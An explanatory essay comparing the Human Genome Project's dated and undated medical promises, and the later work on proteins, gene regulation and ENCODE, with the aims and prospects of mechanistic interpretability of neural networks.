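# The Human Genome Project's promises and the promise to reverse-engineer neural networks

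## What is being compared, and what counts as a receding target

The Human Genome Project was an international research programme that ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of nearly all the chemical units in human DNA. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger and much smaller field in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind today's AI systems, including the language models that answer questions and write code.

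Biologists finished the genome sequence ahead of schedule, but the medical benefits came later and in a different form than many had announced. Interpretability researchers similarly aim to learn what the parts of a network do, then use that knowledge to correct the network or show that it is safe. Several of them, and at least one critic, have compared their work with biology. How much we can learn from the comparison depends on what the two objects are.

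### The genome

DNA consists of two strands, each a chain of chemical units called bases. The four kinds of base are adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G. The human genome, the complete set of a person's DNA, contains about 3 billion of these pairs. Sequencing means determining their order, and *The Human Genome Project*, a question-and-answer sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), describes this as the project's principal task.

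A gene, in the traditional sense, is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a protein, and proteins carry out most of the chemistry of a cell. An enzyme first copies the gene into a related molecule, messenger RNA. A molecular machine called the ribosome then uses the copy to assemble the protein. Humans have around 20,000 such genes, which take up barely 2% of the genome, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026).

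Finding the genes in a finished sequence and looking up their proteins is not enough to explain the body, because cells with the same DNA, such as muscle cells and brain cells, differ in which genes are active, and when. Part of this control comes from enhancers, stretches of DNA where particular combinations of proteins gather and set off the copying of a gene. There are hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. One enhancer may influence several genes, one gene may depend on several enhancers, and the two can lie millions of bases apart with other genes in between. The sequence includes the enhancers but does not mark where they are. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine that it was "embarrassing" that 25 years after the project biologists still did not know where all the enhancers are, let alone which genes they control.

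The NHGRI sheet likens having the sequence to having all the pages of a manual for making a human body, with the work of reading them still ahead. The comparison is fair about the remaining work, but it makes the genome sound a little easier to read than it is, because people write manuals for readers to follow, while the genome is a product of natural selection.

### The neural network

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its unit is the neuron, which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

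$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that, in many networks, maps negative sums to zero or close to it. The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through successive layers of this arithmetic and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

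A neural network's weights start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, checks how much probability it gave to the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The program repeats this billions of times. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but they do not set the weights by hand. *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compares developers to a gardener who has watered and weeded around a tomato plant and still has no idea how the plant works.

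So the developers can read every number in the model without knowing how it does what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably destroy humanity, contrast this with IBM's older chess program, Deep Blue, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what each number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose. No list of purposes exists for the numbers in a trained network. The arithmetic explains the network's output in the same sense that quantum fields explain a car's differential, which is the wrong level of explanation for anyone who wants to know what the gears are for.

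In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that track properties of the text a person would recognise. Researchers call a network's representation of such a property a feature. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights and constants together) and about 524,000 neurons. The team found a neuron that responds to the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go, and others that respond to French. To check that a French neuron mattered, they fixed its activation at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, the error on French passages rose by 8% on average, and other text was almost unaffected. In the largest, switching off one neuron raised that error by 0.2%.

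That is a small functional explanation supported by a causal test, but the researchers would not call it proved. To show that a neuron responds only to French, they would have to decide what counts as French (their neuron also fires on French names in English text) and then rule out rare exceptions in billions of words. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

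### What reverse-engineering would mean, and why people want it for safety

Chris Olah's informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares reverse-engineering a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary for the machine to run. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover the program's variables and logic. In Olah's analogy, the network's parameters are the binary. The analogy is imperfect because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code.

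Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. An intermediate step is to find circuits, which are sets of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. Formally, if the network is a graph $G = (V, E)$ with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, a circuit is a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ that carries out such a step. To fully reverse-engineer a network, researchers would need to divide it into circuits and give a tested account of each one and of how they combine. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that most current research addresses only fragments of that goal.

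A partial explanation of a model can still be useful. Language models in 2024 tended to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked at which parts of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, were most active while it gave this answer. Some of those parts also respond to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

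The safety argument for interpretability starts from the fact that developers can test a model on many inputs, but not in every situation it will meet. Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, compares relying on such tests to approving a drug on clinical trials alone, without studying its biochemistry, in Sequoia Capital's July 2025 podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in an April 2025 essay that better interpretability could help set bounds on a model's possible errors, and that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they lack such bounds. Interpretability-based assurance is evidence from a model's internals used to support a claim that the model is safe to use.

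All of this assumes that a network contains something a human can understand. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott dispute that in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a terabyte-sized model may not compress into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The most direct version of the comparison comes from the interview with Ho. He described a future in which developers shape a model like a bonsai, knowing what each piece of training data does to it. Roelof Botha, an investor at Sequoia Capital who has done some work in genetics, said that it sounded like "a parallel to the Human Genome Project in some sense". People first had to read DNA and understand the building blocks of life, he said, and now they were starting to edit it with CRISPR to cure diseases and improve crops. Ho agreed, saying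 "We think about that analogy a lot", and mentioned Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, on interpreting a model trained on DNA.

In Botha's version of the parallel, editing follows almost directly from reading, and Ho took this as encouragement. Ho acknowledged that Goodfire had not yet "quite cracked" making precise edits to a model without changing anything else. Botha also asked whether the work was a labour of Sisyphus, a pursuit without end, since models keep getting more complex. "In some ways," said Ho, but he thought the methods would keep up, because interpretability researchers use AI models to label what they find and the labels improve as the models do. He estimated that the field would figure it all out in 2028.

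Two years earlier, Gurnee and colleagues had made a more careful argument from biology in an appendix on reasons to expect full interpretability to be possible. Neither training nor natural selection gives a system a reason to be legible to humans, but biologists have still learned a lot about organisms, because organisms work under constraints. They have limited energy and space, store their inheritance in DNA and RNA, and build their machinery out of proteins. Such constraints produce recurring patterns that researchers can learn to recognise. Networks are also constrained, by their number of parameters and by the algorithms their architecture can express. For those discouraged by slow progress, Gurnee and colleagues point to the early molecular biologists, geneticists and neuroscientists, whose material must have looked just as hopeless. These scientists founded disciplines rather than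 declare cells uninterpretable, and biologists came to understand enough to intervene in living systems and engineer them.

As an argument that the thing can be done, this is reasonable. It is no argument that it can be done soon.

Gurnee and colleagues expect reverse-engineering neural networks to take as much effort as interpreting biological systems, which has occupied several generations and is not over. They name no year for finishing it. They count on having better access than biologists do, since a researcher can run any experiment on a network quickly and cheaply and measure every activation exactly.

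Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from the same access. They call interpretability researchers the biochemists of AI, and point out that real biochemists know far more about their subject even though they cannot read the position of every atom. They grant that biology is older and better funded. Still, if full access mattered most, neural networks should be better understood than biochemistry. In one respect, interpretability researchers begin where the genome project ended, because they have the network's complete string of numbers on the first day.

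### Four questions

Botha's worry about Sisyphus needs a sharper form before anyone can check it against a historical record. A receding target is a goal whose promised payoff is put off each time a stage is finished, because a further layer of explanation turns out to be needed. Four questions test for it:

1. Did people promise a payoff, and by when?
2. Did researchers complete the technical stage that was supposed to bring it?
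3. Did the payoff follow?
4. Did researchers then declare a new layer necessary?

Whether a project delivers its promised payoff is a separate question from whether it completes its technical work. The US Congress set 2005 as the target for completing the genome project, and the technical work was finished more than two years early. The medical payoff is harder to judge. According to the NHGRI sheet, genome-based research will "eventually" yield effective diagnostic tools and treatments, but without a date, there is no point at which that promise becomes late. This comparison therefore relies mostly on dated promises.

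It is harder to say what counts as a receding target for neural networks than for the genome, because a genome has a last base pair and nobody has agreed on what a finished explanation of a network would contain. Ho talks about increasing the percentage of a network that researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they have extracted. That percentage measures progress on one method, and it can be high even if the method hasn't found the right parts.

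A yes to the fourth question means little by itself, because scientists constantly find new layers, often while work on the old ones is producing valuable results. It counts as a sign of a receding target only if the answer to the third question is no, and only if this pattern repeats.

A receding target is different from a delay. If slower sequencing machines had delayed the genome until 2008, the project would have been late, but its plan would not have changed and nobody would have needed a new kind of explanation. More money or time can fix a delay, but when a target is receding, they only complete the next stage, and the payoff is still one stage away.

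A quietly narrowed promise is harder to catch, because the answer to the third question is yes. Suppose a field sets out to explain whole networks and later reports success at finding particular faults in them. The faults may be real and the work valuable, perhaps more valuable than the original plan. But the success fulfills a different promise, and the only way to notice is to keep a dated record of the original wording and compare the result with it.

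## What the Human Genome Project promised, 1990 to 2003

In 1988 the US Congress gave the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health money to plan the project. The planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion, and work officially began on 1 October 1990. These figures come from *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), the text of a lecture to the Massachusetts Medical Society. Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist who had led the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) since 1993, often attached dates to the benefits he expected.

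Sequencing was only one of the project's eight goals, Collins told an audience at Harvard Medical School in February 2001 (Harvard Magazine, 2001). The first job was to make maps. A genetic map is a set of recognisable markers along the chromosomes, which researchers use to follow a disease through a family and narrow down where the responsible gene lies. A physical map is an ordered collection of copied DNA fragments from which they can isolate the gene. The maps helped researchers find disease genes before anyone had sequenced much human DNA. The number found this way rose from fewer than 10 by 1990 to more than 100 by 1997, according to Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. The plan also covered the genomes of bacteria, yeast, a roundworm, the fruit fly and the mouse, and it set aside 3% to 5% of the US budget for research on ethical,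 legal and social questions.

The standard for the human sequence was 99.99% accuracy, which still allows about 300,000 errors in 3 billion bases. The laboratories used a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger had developed in the 1970s. An enzyme makes many partial copies of a stretch of DNA, each ending at a known kind of base, and sorting the copies by length reveals which base is at each position. One run reads only several hundred bases, so sequencing a whole genome requires breaking it up, reading the pieces and working out how they fit together.

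The public project first cut the DNA into pieces of about 150,000 bases, mapped each to its place on the chromosomes, and then sequenced them one by one. Celera Genomics, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, skipped the mapping. It sequenced fragments of the whole genome at once and reassembled them with a supercomputer, which took 20,000 hours of processor time. Collins and Venter explained the two methods at a White House (2000) press briefing on 26 June 2000, the day they announced their drafts. By then, the public team had mapped fragments covering 97% of the genome and sequenced 85% of that.

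Both teams published in February 2001, and the public project announced its finished sequence in April 2003. The project cost an estimated $2.7 billion, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Whole genome sequencing could be the next big thing for consumers*. The finished sequence still lacked some highly repetitive regions that could not be sequenced with the methods of the time, and another consortium filled them in only in 2022. But the project did what its planners had said it would do, for less money and in less time than planned.

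### Promises without dates

Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for a sequencing method, called the human sequence the "grail" of human genetics. In a 1992 essay, "A Vision of the Grail", he imagined people carrying their own sequence on a compact disc and being able to say "Here is a human being; it's me!" This promise of self-knowledge has no date and would be hard to test even if it had one. Gilbert kept to the idea after the sequence was nearly done, writing in *Life after the helix* (2003) that "Every organism on Earth is assembled by a set of instructions" in its DNA. He was vaguer about medicine. In 1996 he expected "a tremendous shift" in how doctors attack disease, as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*.

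President Bill Clinton made the best-known medical promises at the ceremony on 26 June 2000. He said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Doctors would increasingly be able "in coming years" to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". He could imagine grandchildren who would know cancer only as "a constellation of stars". He set no date for any cure. The only firm date he gave for future work in the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), was for a virtually error-free version of the sequence, due before the fiftieth anniversary of the double helix, less than three years away.

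Venter came closer to setting a deadline. He told the same audience that about 2,000 Americans died of cancer each day, and that the genome work created "at least the potential" to bring that number to zero "during our lifetimes". Because he claimed only a potential, he could be right even if cancer deaths never fell.

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) called it wise of Clinton to have attached no timetables to such bold predictions. That may have been wise politically, but without dates nobody could check whether the most sweeping promises were being met on time.

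### Collins's dated forecasts

At the press briefing after the ceremony, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would start coming. Venter hoped for some within a few years but said the diseases people care about most could take longer. Collins said that within 10 years people should be able to learn which common illnesses their genes put them at higher risk of. In perhaps 15 or 20 years, he said, there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine".

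In the 1999 lecture, he had already described what this might look like. John, an imaginary 23-year-old patient in 2010, smokes and has high cholesterol. His family has a history of heart trouble, and his father died young. John takes 15 genetic tests for conditions that doctors know how to prevent and declines 10 for conditions that they don't. His results arrive a week after a cheek swab. His risk is 0.4 times the average for prostate cancer and 0.3 times for Alzheimer's disease, but 2.5 times for coronary artery disease, 4 times for colon cancer and 6 times for lung cancer. His lifetime risk of coronary disease is 70%, which implies about 28% for the general population ($0.70 / 2.5 = 0.28$). His doctor prescribes drugs chosen for his genes, and they bring his coronary risk down to normal. John also gives up smoking and plans regular colonoscopies from the age of 45.

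John's story assumes that a few genes can greatly change a person's risk of common diseases. All of his results come from 11 genes, three of which Collins made up, and his sixfold risk of lung cancer comes from just one. Yet earlier in the lecture, Collins had said that common diseases result from environment, lifestyle and "the small effects of many genes". If most effects are small, a test of a few genes cannot usually tell a patient that his risk is several times the average. The following year, when the number of genes that influence diabetes was still unknown, Collins and colleagues wrote that researchers expected five to ten, and perhaps more, each raising the risk slightly.

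Collins also presented a list of predictions by decade in his talks. The fullest surviving version is in the slides for *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010), a talk to science writers. For the twentieth anniversary of the published drafts, the trade magazine GEN revisited his outlook and reported several predictions that are not on those slides, including the only one for 2040.

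| Target year | On Collins's slides | In other accounts of his predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Predictive tests for a dozen conditions; ways to reduce risk for several of them; many primary care providers beginning to practise genetic medicine; genetic testing of embryos widely available and its limits fiercely debated; reasonably effective US laws on genetic discrimination and privacy; access still unequal | The genetic basis of most diseases understood (Harvard Magazine); gene therapy successful for a few conditions (GEN) |
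| 2020 | Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions coming on the market; cancer treatment matched to the molecular fingerprint of the tumour; genetic tests standard in prescribing many drugs; diagnosis of mental illness transformed; signs that altering inherited DNA could be safe | The biological basis of many mental illnesses pinpointed (Harvard Magazine) |
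| 2030 | Genomics-based health care the norm; early detection by molecular monitoring; gene therapy and gene-based drugs for many diseases; a full computer model of the human cell replacing many laboratory experiments; an average lifespan of 90 | A genome sequence for under $1,000; a full catalogue of human ageing genes and trials to extend lifespan (GEN) |
| 2040 | No entry | Gene therapies and gene-based drugs for most diseases (GEN) |

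The slide for 2010 is modest. Two of its six items, the fierce debate and the unequal access, are predictions of trouble, not promises. The figure of a dozen tests can be checked. By 2003, Collins was writing in the World Economic Forum's magazine Global Agenda that he expected tests for "as many as a dozen" common conditions, which made a dozen the maximum.

But Collins was not always so careful. The 2010 list on his slides has only "reasonably effective" laws against genetic discrimination, but the version he printed in *Has the revolution arrived?*, and said he was reproducing verbatim, has a ban. At Harvard he went much further and predicted that "we'll understand the genetic basis of most diseases" by 2010. John gets drugs matched to his genes in 2010, but on the slides this doesn't become standard practice for many drugs until 2020. Neither version of the 2010 list that Collins later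 presented includes the success of gene therapy.

How far the project fell short depends on which promise we judge it by. In 2010 Collins judged that all six predictions on his printed list had come true, with caveats, but he conceded in the same article that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Both can be true, because a dozen genetic tests can exist without most patients ever taking one. Someone who remembered Clinton's speech, or John, would have expected much more than the list predicted.

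An article in the project's own newsletter made the bolder forecast that by 2020 researchers would have identified at least six times as many drugs as the 500 or so that existed in 2000. The article, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory keeps in its archive, also predicted that most side effects would disappear as doctors learned which genes influence a patient's response to a drug.

### The critics

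The loudest objections in the late 1980s were practical. Many scientists thought that the project was technically unrealistic and would take money from other research. Finishing the sequence early showed that the project was feasible. It did not answer other critics, who accepted that biologists could obtain the sequence but denied that it would explain the organism.

Richard Lewontin, a geneticist at Harvard, made this case in a 1992 essay, "The Dream of the Human Genome". He argued that DNA does nothing by itself. Proteins in the cell copy and read it, and a fertilised egg inherits that machinery along with the DNA, so the sequence cannot be the complete instructions for making a person. There is also no single human genome. If people's DNA is 99.9% the same, two people still differ at about 3 million positions, and a single reference sequence cannot show which of those differences matter.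 Even a person's own complete sequence would not determine how that person turns out, because genes interact with the environment and with chance events inside cells as an organism develops.

Lewontin also doubted that finding the gene behind a disease would lead readily to a cure. The history of sickle-cell anaemia up to 2000 supports his doubt. Biologists had known since the 1950s exactly which change in a protein causes the disease, but they had not turned that knowledge into a cure.

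Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science at MIT, argued in *The Century of the Gene* (2000) that the successes of molecular biology had made the gene harder to define. One stretch of DNA can yield several proteins, and which of them a cell makes, and when, depends on the state of the cell. A biologist therefore has to study the system that uses a gene to say what the gene does. Keller still credited the project with showing biologists how much a DNA sequence leaves unexplained.

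This seems a strong reply to Gilbert. It is a much weaker reply to Collins's list for 2010, because a predictive test can work without any explanation of the organism, as long as a DNA variant is reliably associated with a disease. Clinton's promise falls somewhere between the two, since attacking the genetic roots of a disease requires knowing what genes do, but only the genes involved in that disease.

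A Science Musings column of 4 July 2000 called the announcement "a publicity blitz as much as anything else" and said the real story was a century or more of research. The British geneticist Steve Jones, in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Genetics in Medicine*, reported that geneticists were already realizing that "many early hopes were overstated". He thought genetics might be used more for diagnosis than for cure.

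### What supporters said about the work still to come

The people running the projects gave some of the plainest cautions. At the June 2000 briefing, Venter said that working out what the genes do would take "most of this century", and that a single genome was important "but it's not all that useful" without the genomes of other species to compare it with. Collins agreed, and added that biologists would need many other tools to study how the whole genome functions. That year, he and his colleagues called the sequence "the end of a first stage" and listed the next ones: a catalogue of the differences between people's DNA, measurements of which genes are active in which cells, and large-scale studies of proteins.

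In the 1999 lecture, Collins also called new gene and drug therapies the real payoff of genetic research, but said that they would "generally require many more years of intensive research". He wanted more research, too, before anyone tested whole populations for hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. Some people with the altered gene never show any sign of illness, and doctors could not tell from the test who would become ill. The disease otherwise looked ideal for mass genetic testing, because it is common, a single change in one gene causes most cases, and regular bloodletting allows patients to live a normal lifespan.

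Biologists had therefore announced several further layers of work before they finished the first, including the later turn to proteins and gene activity. That is a reason not to treat every new layer as a sign that the goal was moving further away, but it does not excuse the way politicians sold the project. Clinton listed the remaining steps in order: complete the sequence, identify every gene, discover what the genes and their proteins do, and then turn the knowledge into treatments. But a few minutes earlier, he had told the same audience that humankind was "on the verge of gaining immense, new power to heal".

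## What the sequence did not explain: proteins, gene regulation and epigenetic marks, 2001 to 2015

The next step on Clinton's list, after completing the sequence, was to identify every gene. One of the project's stated goals, as Salzberg (2018) recalls in *Open questions*, was to find "the location of the estimated 100,000 human genes". The two draft sequences of 2001 contained about a third of that number, and the count has since fallen to about 20,000.

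### Fewer genes, more proteins

The old figure came partly from a rough calculation, which *The Gene Guessing Game* (2000) reconstructs. If the genome has 3 billion bases and an average gene takes up 30,000 of them, there is room for 100,000 genes side by side. But genes do not fill the genome. On chromosomes 21 and 22, which researchers had just finished sequencing, the average gene was at least 28,000 bases long, and genes took up only 32.4% of the DNA. The corrected estimate is

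$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.324}{28{,}000} \approx 35{,}000$$

Earlier laboratory estimates of the variety of messenger RNA in mammalian cells had suggested between 20,000 and 40,000 genes. The fourth edition of the textbook *Genes* gave that range and called 100,000 the upper limit, but the fifth and sixth editions gave 100,000 as the estimate.

Estimates of the number of human genes kept falling after the draft genome sequences came out. In 2001 one team reported 31,000 genes and the other 26,588, plus about 12,000 doubtful ones. According to *CHESS* (2018), a catalogue of human genes, later estimates were 24,000 in 2004, 20,500 in 2007 and 19,000 in 2014.

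The shorter list of genes did not make the body easier to explain, because a cell can make several proteins from one gene, mainly by alternative splicing. The parts of a human gene that end up in the messenger RNA, called exons, are separated by longer stretches called introns. The cell first copies the whole gene into RNA, then cuts out the introns and joins the exons. It can also leave out an exon or use one in place of another, which produces a different protein. A gene with three optional exons could in principle yield $2^3 = 8$ versions.

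In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium, a large group of laboratories set up to catalogue the working parts of the genome, reported 20,687 protein-coding genes, with an average of 3.9 different protein-coding transcripts (RNA copies) each. That makes about 81,000 transcripts, which is not far from the old guess for the number of genes. This total may overstate the number of working proteins, because cells also make RNA that seems to serve no purpose, which the full title of the CHESS paper calls "extensive transcriptional noise".

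The low gene count meant that biologists could not list the body's proteins from the DNA sequence alone and had to study the proteins directly, but it did not break any promise to patients.

### Why proteins are harder to read than DNA

Proteomics is the large-scale study of the proteins a cell makes, including their amounts, modifications and interactions. In 2001, the year the draft genomes were published, Samir Hanash brought researchers together in Virginia to found the Human Proteome Organization. *Reflections on the HUPO Human Proteome Project*, a history written ten years into the organisation's main project, lists its first targets as the proteins of blood plasma, the liver and the brain.

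DNA is easy to copy because each strand is a template for the other. An enzyme can turn a few molecules into billions, enough for a sequencing machine to read. Proteins are folded chains of amino acids, and no known enzyme can copy a protein by using it as a template. Researchers therefore have to detect whatever protein molecules are in the sample, however few there are. In blood plasma, the most common protein is more than a billion times as abundant as some of the rare ones, which may include proteins that have leaked from diseased tissue.

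There is also no single set of proteins to find. Nearly all of a person's cells share one genome, which changes little over a lifetime, but the proteins in those cells differ between the liver and the brain and can change within hours.

The usual tool is mass spectrometry. An enzyme cuts the proteins into short pieces, an instrument weighs the pieces, and software compares the results with those predicted from the genome. Researchers in proteomics therefore depended on the genome project even as they tried to explain what the sequence could not. They cannot always tell which whole molecule a piece came from, because several splice versions may share it and because cells attach phosphates and other chemical groups to finished proteins, which can change what the proteins do.

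The Human Proteome Organization announced its Human Proteome Project in Sydney in 2010 and launched it in Geneva in 2011. Its chair, Gilbert Omenn, compared it to the Human Genome Project. In *The HUPO Human Proteome Project (HPP), a Global Health Research Collaboration* (2012), Omenn wrote that the project would lay a foundation for more accurate diagnosis and more effective treatment, but he gave no date for either. The scientific aims were more definite. According to *Accelerating the search for the missing proteins in the human proteome* (2017), they included finding at least one protein for every protein-coding gene and as many of its splice versions and modifications as possible.

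*A high-stringency blueprint of the human proteome* (2020), published for the Human Proteome Project's tenth anniversary, reported good evidence for 90.4% of the predicted human proteins. This was an achievement, but the percentage does not measure how many forms of each protein, called proteoforms, had been found. *The Human Proteoform Project* (2021) proposed another international effort to map these forms, on the scale of the Human Genome Project "in both funding and time". The effort was expected to help biologists work out what proteins do "in the decades ahead".

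Many researchers had hoped for quicker results from protein biomarkers, proteins in the blood that would reveal a disease before any symptoms. Few of the early candidates reached the clinic, and a test for ovarian cancer shows why. In 2002 a group of US government scientists and their colleagues reported that a pattern of blood proteins had correctly identified all 50 women with the disease in a test group and wrongly flagged only 3 of 66 women without it. If the test performed as well in screening 100,000 apparently healthy women, of whom 1 in 2,500 had an undetected tumour, it would find all 40 cancers but also raise about 4,500 false alarms ($99{,}960 \times 3/66$), and confirming a suspected ovarian cancer can require surgery.

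The pattern itself was also in doubt, because statisticians who reanalysed the data found that differences in how the laboratory had processed the samples could explain some of it. Other protein studies risked similar errors, since protein levels vary with how long a sample sits before freezing, and the inflammation caused by many diseases raises the same proteins. A laboratory could find hundreds of candidate proteins by studying a few dozen patients, but checking each candidate took years and required thousands of patients.

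### Switches in the DNA

In 1961 the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that regulator proteins control genes by binding to DNA near them. Five years later Walter Gilbert, who later called the human sequence a grail, confirmed the idea by isolating such a protein from bacteria. For the rest of the century biologists were confident that they understood the basics, as Erika Check Hayden recounts in *Life is complicated* (Nature, 2010).

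Biologists now call most of these proteins transcription factors. They bind at the promoter, where the copying of a gene starts, and at enhancers, which may be far away. The DNA elements and proteins that determine when and where each gene is active form its regulatory network. The binding sites are hard to find from the sequence alone because they are so short. A particular sequence of eight bases turns up by chance about once in every $4^8 = 65{,}536$ bases, or about 46,000 times in one strand of the genome. Most of these matches may do nothing, and many transcription factors also bind to slight variations of a sequence.

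In 2003, the year the genome project ended, the NHGRI started the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, to find all the functional elements in the genome. Elise Feingold, one of its programme directors, told Dahl (2004), in *Genomics*, that the ultimate goal was a reference work that would help researchers understand human biology and develop "new strategies for preventing and treating disease". This goal, again, had no deadline. The consortium began with a pilot study of 1% of the genome and expanded to the rest in 2007, according to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*.

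The 2012 results came from 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types. To find where a transcription factor binds, the researchers fixed the cell's proteins to its DNA and broke the DNA into fragments. They then used an antibody to pull out the transcription factor and sequenced the DNA attached to it. They also used an enzyme that cuts DNA most readily where other proteins can reach it. In this way they identified 399,124 regions that looked like enhancers and 70,292 that looked like promoters.

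They also measured which parts of the DNA touch one another, covering 1% of the genome in four cell types. On average, the starting point of a gene touched 3.9 distant elements, and each of those elements touched 2.5 starting points. Between 50% and 60% of the long-range contacts appeared in only one of the four cell types, so a map of the contacts in one cell type would be a poor guide to those in another.

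The result that made the news was a different one. The consortium wrote that their data had enabled them to "assign biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". To them, a functional element was a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or that shows a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a bound protein. The 80% therefore depends heavily on what they counted:

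| What the consortium counted | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the elements they had measured, in at least one cell type | 80.4% |
| DNA that cells copy into RNA | 62% |
| DNA with strong histone marks (chemical changes to its packaging) | 56.1% |
| All elements except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open DNA | 15.2% |
| Regions where transcription factors and similar proteins bind | 8.1% |
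| Exact binding sequences or protein "footprints", the strictest standard | 8.5% |
| Protein-coding parts of exons, for comparison | 1.2% |

The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur, with Zheng, Price and other colleagues, attacked the definition in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). Mutations that break DNA the body needs do harm, and people who carry them tend to leave fewer descendants. Over millions of years, such DNA therefore changes more slowly than DNA the body doesn't need. By this measure, they argued, less than 10% of the human genome is functional. If 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would have to keep its function indefinitely without help from natural selection, as though no mutation could ever harm it.

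Graur and colleagues also found a logical error in the claim. Working enhancers have certain biochemical signatures, but it does not follow that everything with those signatures is a working enhancer. They accused the consortium of using "function" for anything that DNA does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) also reported criticism of the definition as extremely loose.

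Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended the consortium in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argued that the usual measure of conservation is circular because it uses certain repetitive sequences as the standard of comparison, on the assumption that they have no function. They added that regulatory DNA can change more freely than protein-coding DNA and still function.

A group of ENCODE scientists gave a more cautious answer the following year. *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014) compared three kinds of evidence for function: biochemical activity, conservation in evolution, and the effects of altering the DNA. Each can miss functional DNA. Researchers have deleted long, highly conserved stretches without seeing any effect on the animal, perhaps because another stretch does the same job. Some estimates of the conserved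 share of the genome were two to three times the usual 5%. But Kellis and colleagues conceded that biochemical signatures alone do not prove function. The transcription factor GATA1, for example, is essential at some enhancers in developing red blood cells, but it also binds at many other sites where nobody has found it to have an effect.

Graur and colleagues had the stronger argument about the word "function". Even the higher estimates of conserved DNA are far below 80%, and the consortium's own strictest count was 8.5%. The maps were still useful because they showed other researchers where to look. The consortium later tightened its definition. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020), a biochemical activity counts only if it has a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome.

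Researchers face the same problem when they interpret neural networks, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded when the French neurons were active and also switched them off.

### Marks on the packaging

Epigenetic marks are chemical changes to DNA or its packaging that affect gene activity without changing the sequence. The best known is DNA methylation, in which an enzyme attaches a small chemical group to a cytosine, usually one followed by a guanine. A gene is usually inactive when its promoter is methylated, but methylation within the gene itself tends to be associated with activity.

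The other marks are on histones, the proteins that cells wind their DNA around. Enzymes add chemical groups to the histones or remove them. H3K27ac, for example, is an acetyl group on the 27th amino acid, a lysine (K), of histone H3. It is common at active promoters and enhancers, while H3K27me3, a different mark on the same lysine, is common on genes that the cell keeps switched off. Cells can pass on patterns of these marks when they divide, which helps to explain how a liver cell and a brain cell with the same DNA stay different.

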